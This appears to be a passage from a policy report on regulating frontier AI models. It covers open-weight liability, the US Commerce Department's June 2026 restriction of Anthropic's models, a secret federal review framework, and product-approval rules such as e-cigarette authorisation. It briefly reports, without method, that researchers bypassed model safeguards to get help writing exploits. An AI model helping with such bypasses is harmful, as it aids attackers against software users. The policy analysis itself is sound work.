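California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have put most of the responsibility on the original developer. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions, would cause or enable a catastrophe, and had to account for later modifications in its safety testing. Responsibility passed to whoever modified the model only if the further training used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. At the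 prices assumed earlier, that much computation costs about $42 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly all versions modified by others.

Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not foresee or control the changes others make to their models. The reply is that only the developer can test a model before its weights are published, and publication cannot be undone. Both arguments have merit, and the "reasonable care" standard would have left a court to weigh them after a disaster.

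The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS described as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. The final text applied this duty only to copies that the developer controlled. Some had feared early on that it would extend to every downloaded copy, which would have made open release impossible. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contain no shutdown duty.

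The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements, but not from testing. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same testing duties as developers of comparable closed models.

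Mistral Large 4 shows how narrow the exemption is. Anyone offering the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, and under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence with that kind of condition does not count as free. The model may also have used too much training compute to qualify. With 52 billion active parameters, it would reach 10^25 FLOP, even without reinforcement learning, after about 32 trillion training tokens, which is a plausible amount for a model of its kind. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't make clear how the model is classified.

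The Commission's threshold for modified models, a third of the original computation, leaves a large gap if the original developer tests only for much cheaper modifications. Suppose the developer's test covers modifications that cost up to $10,000, and people who modify the model have to run their own test only if they spend more than $17 million. Nobody would have to examine what a company could do to the model with $1 million.

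A law could close the gap by setting one spending threshold for both the original developer and anyone who alters the model. The original developer would have to show that the model stays acceptable after alterations costing up to, say, $100,000, and anyone who spent more would have to test the result. Hobbyists and most small firms would never need to test their altered models. Raising the threshold would exempt more of them but make the original developer's test harder to pass. Only people who obey the law would test their alterations, which is a reason to put most of the effort into the test before publication.

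### Open weights in the American bills

The FRONTIER Act counts publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so a developer that had already offered the model through its servers would need a new risk report by the time it published the weights. After publication, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

Under Senator Warner's bill, a developer that misses its deadline can avoid the penalty only by withdrawing the model, which it cannot effectively do once the weights are public. The rule would therefore be harsher for open-weight developers, although they could comply by giving access on time.

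The American AI Security Act could restrict open release the most, because the NSA's recommendations would generally be binding. If the NSA was worried about a closed model, it could recommend a filter or closer monitoring, but neither would help once the weights were public. For an open-weight model, it could recommend keeping the weights private or removing dangerous material from the training data, which might mean retraining the model from scratch. Congress could prevent an accidental ban by requiring the NSA to measure how much risk publication adds, or to justify in writing any recommendation against publication. A rule against publishing weights might also face a free-speech challenge, as controls on published encryption code once did.

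Another bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If Congress passed both bills, one part of the government could promote open release while another part advised against it.

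### Foreign models and the lag

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would not need an American agency's permission to publish them. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on outside data, put the overall gap at 4 to 8 months.

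The size of the gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by four months on short tasks and by almost seven months on long simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer of the long tests and considered them weaker evidence. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The closed models in the comparison were released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought large improvements in April 2026. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that open-weight models had not yet matched those improvements.

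A lower price can partly make up for lower ability. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on these attacks than a closed model from seven months earlier.

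The prices have attracted companies too. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Chinese models' true share of American use could be higher, because OpenRouter's records don't cover companies that run a model on their own machines. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

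Although American law cannot reach Moonshot, it can reach a company like Anysphere. Congress could forbid American businesses to sell, host or build on a covered model that no recognised evaluator has tested. Under a similar EU rule, a company that builds a model into a product sold in the EU takes on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market. Such rules can protect a hospital from a foreign model's hidden faults, but they mainly affect businesses that obey them and do little to stop a criminal, who can download the weights from a site abroad.

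Current proposals on Chinese models are narrower and would not test what the models can do. The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, which Representatives Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on such models, according to MeriTalk. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) describes an earlier bill that would have kept all AI systems from foreign adversaries out of federal agencies. Neither bill would affect private use.

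In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees went further, proposing to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their report also accused some Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities through unauthorised distillation. A bill from April would have had the government consider sanctions against companies that do this, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sanctions could lose a developer customers and suppliers, but they could not remove its published weights from circulation.

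Governments can still test foreign models without their developers' permission. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* shows that CAISI tested that earlier Moonshot model only after its weights were public. CAISI and UK AISI were quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on its servers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes published that assessment on 23 July. They had no power to stop Moonshot from releasing the weights, and it did so, but organisations had a few days' warning of what the model could do.

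These limits weaken the case for holding back an American open-weight model that is no better than the Chinese ones. Holding it back would lead American companies to use more Chinese models, and Uren considers that a bigger danger than any specific security flaw in those models. The case is stronger for a model well ahead of every other open-weight model. By AISI's figures, keeping its weights private might give defenders four to seven months to prepare before a foreign developer published a similar model.

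### Server first, weights later

A developer can use part of that time by offering a model through its servers before publishing the weights. Mistral did this with Large 4. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview in which it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests. It also gave security companies and government authorities private access to examine the model's hacking ability more closely, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that these testers would get a version with fewer restrictions.

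Mistral planned to publish Large 4's weights on 27 October. They appeared on Hugging Face two days later, 23 days after the preview began. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access" (CNA, *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*). He saw this as protection for customers, since nobody could cut them off.

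The preview let Mistral observe real requests, including attempts to get past the safeguards, while it could still withdraw the model. Testers given fewer restrictions could also better judge what the model would do for an attacker who had removed its refusals. But server access does not normally let testers alter a model as freely as someone with the weights can. To train the model further within a stated budget, they need either the weights or a secure service on which the developer runs the training for them. Handing over the weights risks theft or a leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

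Mistral also kept training Large 4 during the preview. It told Journal du Net that the published version should score even better, and CNA reported that the released model was an upgrade from the one Mistral had unveiled. Unless the government testers received the final version too, they examined a weaker model than the one anyone can now download. For a closed model, a reviewer could correct such a mistake after release. A law on open weights would need to start the review only when the developer submits the exact weights it intends to publish, and require at least a short new test if they change.

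The server stage could also be longer for a model with new abilities and shorter for one that adds little. Large 4 was probably closer to the second kind. News.at reported that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of it on a general index of ability, although Mistral claimed to lead them in some respects, including computer security. Another month of restricted access would have given defenders some extra time if that claim was right, but if it was wrong, attackers could already download a model at least as useful.

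## Government discretion over access: the United States in 2026

Congress has not passed any of the bills for mandatory testing, but federal officials have controlled access to new models without such a law. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut off two models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI released a model only to a short list of customers at the government's request. Official policy throughout was that developers submitted their models for review voluntarily.

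### An order that ruled out licences

The hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos in April also alarmed officials in Washington. Some of them publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The executive order they drafted in May was milder. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before offering it to other selected users, and the draft expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Some industry officials still wanted the period cut to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

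President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows a developer to ask whether its model counts as covered under the NSA's classified hacking test. The developer may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

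The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it to themselves. If a developer used the whole 30 days and its partners then had the model for two weeks, everyone else would wait 44 days.

The ban on licensing is also narrow. It only prevents officials from treating the order's section on frontier models as authority for a licence. A later section preserves every department's existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under an older law, and it did so ten days after Trump signed the order.

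Even the voluntary part puts some pressure on developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned clients of the law firm Skadden in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

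Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it later sued for government records. That night Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers but kept its other models available.

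Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, a private notice by which the Commerce Department requires one company to get an export licence. Companies normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence, but a letter imposes the requirement at once, without a public rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, since it covered every foreign national.

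Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

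Under US export rules, revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The letter therefore covered a Canadian working in Boston, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees.

It is much less clear that answering a foreigner's question is an export at all. The model stays on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only its answers. The Harvard Law Review called the question unsettled. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners remote access to software is not an export unless they also receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

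Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls within weeks, so the court may never have to decide that point.

### Why a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice. A user's internet address and bank card show roughly where the person lives, but not their citizenship. Even a foreign passport wouldn't prove that a user is a foreign person under export rules, because those rules exclude permanent residents of the United States from that category. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

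If a model had a million users, 200,000 of them foreign nationals, a check that identified 99% of the foreign nationals would still leave 2,000 with access, and Anthropic could face a penalty for each. Blocking all users was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

A rule based on nationality was also a poor match for the danger, because an American criminal could use any way around Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, the American would have kept his access, while UK AISI's testers and a French hospital's security staff would have lost theirs. The order protected the public from American attackers only because Anthropic had to go further than it required.

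### Evidence that stayed private

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The public account of the government's concern comes mostly from the press and Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's summary of the reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Users could then get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

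Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too. Even if that is true, the government could still have had a good reason to act, because the same bypass does more harm in a model that is better at hacking. To settle the dispute, outsiders would need to know how much effort the bypass took, what help the model gave afterwards, and whether attackers could get similar help from other models, none of which officials published.

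The reported approval of Fable 5 before its release makes the missing evidence more important. The bypass may have been new, the government's tests may have missed it, or the officials who tested the model may have had less influence than those who later stopped it. These explanations call for different remedies, such as a plan for responding to new bypasses, better tests, or clearer authority within the government.

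The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. Two days later, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department with questions about its action, saying they had learned the legal basis from public accounts and conversations with experts (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

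### Approval customer by customer

Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that the company had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted.

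The controls had never required American citizens to have a licence to use the models, but Anthropic had cut off access for everyone. The annex's list of exemptions for foreign nationals therefore became, in practice, a list of the organisations that could use Mythos 5 at all. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government did not publish their names or explain how it had chosen them. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls on both models.

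OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, after first showing the model to the government. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" that offered the best route to wider availability. Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. The White House maintained that it had neither required nor granted permission.

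Both accounts can be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, and it did not need a licence to release the model. But it had just seen the Commerce Department remove a rival's models from the market in an evening. OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat a request as an instruction, especially since officials could send it the same kind of letter.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
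| Status when restricted | Fable 5 already public for three days | Not yet released |
| Form of restriction | Written order, with threatened penalties | Request |
| Period | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |
| Access in the meantime | Nobody at first, then listed organisations for Mythos 5 only | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Formal way to get a decision | Application for an export licence | None |

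The milder procedure gave OpenAI less legal protection in one respect, because a company that complies with a request has no order to appeal. Anthropic could have applied for a licence or challenged the letter. Axios reported that OpenAI said the reviews were not sustainable.

### A seven-page framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework that Trump's order called for by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. According to Protect Democracy, an unnamed White House official acknowledged on 3 August that the framework was unclassified but said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

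Smaller developers had some of the least information. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Stan also reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. A large company that knows the rules can schedule its tests and launch around them, while a newcomer may learn of a requirement only when an official objects to its model.

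The framework doesn't require the government or the companies to publish a review's results, or even to say that a review took place. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Altman had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", and customers know about that review only because he chose to mention it.

Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining a related cybersecurity programme, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangements. The government refused to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

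On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, but had to supply an index describing them (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Its text was still secret as of 6 November.

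The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps he was mistaken, or only part of the document is classified, or someone classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

The rest of the index lists 28 records from 25 June to 17 September, almost all emails, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners they had cleared to use a model before its release. The government took these names from confidential customer lists it had received. So the companies apparently proposed customers and officials approved them, which supports Altman's description. This process also makes the White House's statement about GPT-5.6 look narrow, since clearing a customer is a kind of permission even if releasing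 the model requires none.

The government identified only one document on the framework's legal authority, a draft of the executive order from 24 May with comments about legal powers, and withheld it as confidential advice. Companies could not learn from the reply which law allowed officials to review their models or choose their customers.

Later announcements did not explain how the reviews work. The September accord deals with companies' internal controls. A federal task force that Trump announced in October must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That report is due by 1 February 2027 and could explain the reviews, but it does not have to.

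### Emergency measure or improvised licence

Critics of the government's actions included David Sacks, the libertarian Cato Institute and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. They saw the actions as an improvised licensing system, or as a tool that officials could use against companies they disliked. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. But she objected that the process had no published criteria or fixed timetable, and seemed to depend on companies deciding that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

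Officials can make a good case for having acted quickly in June. If a public model can help users break into computers, each day of access gives attackers more opportunities, and normal rule-making takes months. A detailed public explanation could have told attackers how the bypass worked. The voluntary framework was still seven weeks from completion, and Congress had not created a procedure for suspending a model. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Just Security suggested that without wider safety rules, the Commerce Department might have had no tool other than private letters to individual companies.

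This argument is much stronger for the first few days than for what followed. Anthropic could have kept the models offline while officials explained the problem to it in confidence. Urgency also can't justify secrecy about the names of trusted partners months later, or about a framework that officials had eight weeks to write.

The suspicion of favouritism is harder to assess. Just Security noted that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in February had made some people wonder whether the government had singled the company out. The reported warning came from another American company. Nobody has shown that this company was a competitor, but under a secret process outsiders cannot check whether it stood to gain from the suspension.

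There is also evidence against that suspicion. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. They may have treated the companies differently because Fable 5 was already public, so only an immediate order could stop people from using it, whereas OpenAI could delay its launch. The public facts support the charge of improvised licensing more strongly than the charge of revenge, since officials decided without a published rule who could use new models.

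### What would limit official discretion

Officials need some freedom to respond to unforeseen dangers, but the events of June suggest several limits that would preserve that freedom.

A developer should be able to tell in advance whether its model is likely to face review. De Mooy pointed out that export rules have long set public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish a threshold based on computing power or general hacking ability and keep the detailed test classified. Mayer Brown suggested using an existing public category for newly controlled technologies, so that all developers would know what concerned the government. Officials could still review a model just below the threshold if they gave their reasons in writing.

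Written reasons also help a developer repair its model, because a company can't fix a fault that nobody has described to it. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic could give only its "understanding" of the government's concern. Software researchers who find a flaw often tell the maker privately and publish the details about 90 days later, when users have had time to install a fix. A reviewer could do the same with a bypass. Under that timetable, the public would have learned the reasons for the June order by 10 September, unless officials could show that publication was still dangerous.

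The order also had no end date, as Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice". A licence decision could also have been slow, because export rules generally give the government up to 90 days to decide or pass the case to the president. By Epoch's count, the leading model typically keeps its place for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could have lost its lead before it received a decision. An emergency order could instead lapse after two weeks unless an official renewed it and explained what testers had learned. Early access for trusted partners also needs a deadline, or a 30-day review could lead to a much longer period of restricted sales.

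Equal treatment requires evidence about other models. If Anthropic says its rivals have the same weakness, testers can try the bypass on comparable models and compare how much help each one gives. Trying a known bypass on five models should take much less time than five full reviews. If several models gave similar help, officials would have to restrict them all, restrict none, or explain why they treated them differently. Testing comparable models would also make it harder for a company to get a competitor's product removed by filing a complaint.

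Under a timetable built on these limits, officials might have sent the order on 12 June, given Anthropic a confidential description of the bypass the next day, and finished checking other companies' models by 19 June. The order would have expired on 26 June unless someone who had not taken part in the original decision agreed to extend it.

An independent appeal is especially important when the reviewer relies on secret evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, although a company can still argue that an official exceeded the law or violated the Constitution. A judge with a security clearance could examine the evidence in private, as judges already do in some intelligence cases. The right of appeal would also have to cover informal pressure. The law could let a developer treat any request to delay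 a model for more than a week as a formal order, which officials would then have to justify or withdraw. The bills before Congress would create some of these protections.

The officials who judge whether a model is dangerous should not also choose its customers. Early access is valuable because a bank or security company that gets the model first can find flaws in its own systems weeks before its competitors can find theirs. An official who decides who gets early access can reward allies even if every judgement about the model itself is honest. Protect Democracy argued that when the criteria are secret, neither the public nor the excluded companies can tell whether this has happened.

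Giving defenders early access is still a sensible policy. The reviewer could set conditions, such as a verified identity, responsibility for important systems and a record of how the model is used, and the developer could then admit any organisation that met them. A separate body could handle complaints from those the developer turned away. At present, the names apparently come from the developers' customer lists. Trump's order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others, should get help, but many of these may not be customers of a frontier developer. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could also miss out, although large companies and governments depend on their code.

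## Product rules that kept goods off the market

In June 2026 American officials took two AI models off the market, although no law prohibited them. Approval rules have also kept fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, new pistol designs and genetically modified crops off the market without an explicit ban, and critics fear that mandatory testing would do the same to AI models. Yet dozens of new drugs pass America's very strict review of medicines every year.

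### What counts as a de facto ban

A de facto ban is a rule that doesn't explicitly prohibit a product but leaves almost nobody able to sell it lawfully. Whether a rule has this effect can depend on the product, the seller and the period, so anyone who calls a rule a de facto ban has to specify all three. The American rules on e-cigarettes, for example, allowed some tobacco-flavoured products onto the market during years when they kept out every fruit-flavoured one.

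A practical test of whether a rule amounts to a ban is whether a competent seller who meets every legal requirement can get the product on sale while it is still worth selling. A strict rule allows this. Aircraft certification takes years and is very expensive, but new airliners do reach the airlines. A slow rule delays the sale, and it becomes a de facto ban if the product loses its value during the wait.

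Some legislators write conditions to keep a product off the market, while others expect sellers to comply and then find that none can. Sellers cannot sell the product in either case, but legislators who never wanted a ban have a reason to fix the rule.

Approval rates are a poor guide to whether a rule kept goods off the market, because they depend on who applies. An agency may approve only 1% of applications because most were hopeless, or 95% because its rules deterred everyone else from applying.

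### The applicant's calculation

A company that thinks only about money will apply for approval if:

*p × V × d > C*

Here *p* is the chance of approval, *V* is the product's value if the company could sell it immediately, *d* is the share of that value left when the decision arrives, and *C* is the cost of applying, including the tests.

Suppose the product is worth $50 million, applying costs $5 million and the decision comes immediately, so that *d* is 1. The company breaks even if the chance of approval is 10%. At 90%, the application has an expected value of $45 million, and the company should apply. At 1%, the expected value is $500,000, and the company will not apply, even though no official has rejected the product.

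Delay raises the chance of approval a company needs to justify applying. If the product loses half its value every six months, a one-year wait leaves $12.5 million, and the company needs a 40% chance. A two-year wait leaves about $3.1 million, so even certain approval would not justify the cost. If the product kept its value, applying could still be worthwhile despite the same wait. A smaller company with a product worth $4 million would never apply, even if the review were quick and lenient.

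Five conditions can turn a permission into a prohibition by changing one of these numbers:

1. A standard that nobody can meet. The chance of approval is zero whatever the applicant spends.
2. A cost above the product's value. Even a certain approval would lose money.
3. Too few reviewers. The queue uses up the product's value.
4. Silence that counts as refusal. Officials can keep a product off the market by doing nothing.
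5. Discretion without limits. The applicant cannot estimate the chance of approval or design the product to improve it.

A shortage of reviewers has this effect only where the law has no deemed approval.

### Flavoured e-cigarettes

A 2009 US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise any tobacco product that was not on the market by 15 February 2007. The FDA extended the requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016. The applicant must show that sales would be appropriate for protecting public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025). The FDA weighs the smokers who might switch to the product against the people, especially teenagers, who might start using nicotine because of it. Tobacco products on sale before the 2007 date need no authorisation, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Products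 Marketing Orders*, so the rule never applied to older cigarette brands.

Companies with e-cigarettes already on sale had to apply to FDA by 9 September 2020. The totals below add up the yearly counts in FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics*. The agency says elsewhere that these counts are generally accurate to within 10%.

| Stage | E-cigarette products, October 2019 to September 2025 |
|---|---|
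| Applications received | 26.6 million |
| Refused at the first administrative check | 19.8 million |
| Refused for lack of the information that a scientific review needs | 5.2 million |
| Denied | 1.5 million |
| Withdrawn or closed | 83,000 |
| Authorised | 39 |

That is about one authorisation for every 680,000 applications, but the ratio makes the rule look stricter than it was. The Tax Foundation, a policy institute, points out that each variant of a product needs its own application. A single company submitted more than 17 million. Many applicants could also profit from applying with no hope of approval. A thin application cost almost nothing to copy, and under a 2019 court order a product whose maker applied on time could stay on sale for up to a year while the FDA considered it.

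By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, four menthol ones and no sweet ones. Because flavours attract teenagers, it wanted evidence that a flavoured product helped adult smokers switch or quit more than a tobacco-flavoured one did. Before the 2020 deadline it had told applicants that it did not expect long-term studies, but in an internal memo in July 2021 it said that an application would probably fail without either a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time. In a second memo a month later, it accepted other studies that reliably compared the flavours over time.

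Two makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied to sell their products. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that argument, holding that the FDA's denials of their applications were consistent enough with its earlier guidance and that the agency could develop its standard by deciding cases. The Court sent back to the lower court the question of whether it mattered that the FDA had ignored the companies' marketing plans. In a separate case it ruled 7–2 that shops, as well as manufacturers, may challenge a denial.

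So the FDA acted lawfully on that point, but applicants still learned the pass mark only after they had filed. Lower-court judges have since disagreed about whether the result amounts to a ban. In January 2026, Judge Cory Wilson of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told the FDA that being "effectively at 100% denial on a certain class of products" amounted to a de facto ban, according to Tobacco Reporter. In another decision, the same court called the standard "a balancing test, not a ban", according to the FDA Law Blog. Then on 19 August a panel cancelled several denials because the FDA had adopted its standard without inviting public comment, according to Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA’s E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026).

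In May 2026 one company, Glas, won FDA authorisation for mango and blueberry e-cigarettes. Its devices work only after users prove their age with an identity document and connect the device to their phone. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that Glas's data showed no significant advantage over tobacco flavour, whereas Juul and NJOY had demonstrated one for their menthol products. The FDA decided that Glas did not need to show such an advantage because teenagers were unlikely to use the device. Vaping companies had lobbied President Trump for months beforehand, according to CBS News.

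The rule effectively banned fruit flavours from the first denials in 2021 until May 2026. The menthol authorisations suggest that the standard was not impossible to meet, but no fruit-flavoured product met it, and officials authorised the first one by using their discretion to waive it. For tobacco flavours, the rule was strict and slow. By late August, 48 e-cigarettes had been authorised in total, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026).

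The FDA took an average of 507 days to complete its reviews of tobacco products, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit summarised in Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco Applications to End 2025* (2026). Nearly 132,000 applications were still pending at the end of 2025, and their makers had waited an average of 1,266 days. The law gives the FDA 180 days, but a product stays unlawful until the agency authorises it, even after the deadline passes. Altria, a tobacco company, sued over the delays in September 2026 and claimed that the FDA had never met the deadline. The agency has been improving. Koplow (2026), in *CTP Acting Director Statement*, reported that it had cut its backlog by about 70% in 2025 and authorised six nicotine pouches within three months of starting their scientific review.

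The rule's main purpose was to protect teenagers without depriving smokers of a less harmful product. Teenage vaping has fallen to its lowest level in ten years, and CBS News reported that the crackdown on flavours was credited with part of the decline. But some sellers ignore the rule. Thousands of unauthorised products are on sale, according to GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026), and AP reported that teenagers who still vape mostly use illegal disposable e-cigarettes from China, in fruit and candy flavours. For years, adult smokers could not legally buy a fruit-flavoured alternative, though cigarettes remained on sale.

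### A pistol that nobody made

California forbids dealers to sell a new handgun model until it appears on a state list called the roster. To prevent accidents, the state has since 2007 required new semiautomatic pistols to have an indicator that shows when the chamber is loaded and a mechanism that stops the gun from firing when the magazine is out. In 2013 it added a third requirement, microstamping, in which the pistol marks each cartridge case with a tiny identifying code as it fires. Police could then trace a case left at a crime scene to a particular gun.

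By 2013, manufacturers had got 32 semiautomatic pistols onto the roster under the 2007 requirements, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law* (2023). After the microstamping requirement took effect, the roster gained no new models for ten years, because no manufacturer in the world made a pistol with that feature. The same agency ran the same approval process throughout, so the new standard is by far the most likely explanation for the halt.

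Californians could still buy pistols that were on the roster before 2013. But a manufacturer that changed an old design had to resubmit it under the current rules, even if the change made the gun safer. The National Rifle Association's magazine, America's 1st Freedom, complained about this in *Divided Appeals Panel Upholds California Ban On Post-2013 Pistols* (2018). The exemption therefore kept pistols on sale but limited them to 2013 technology.

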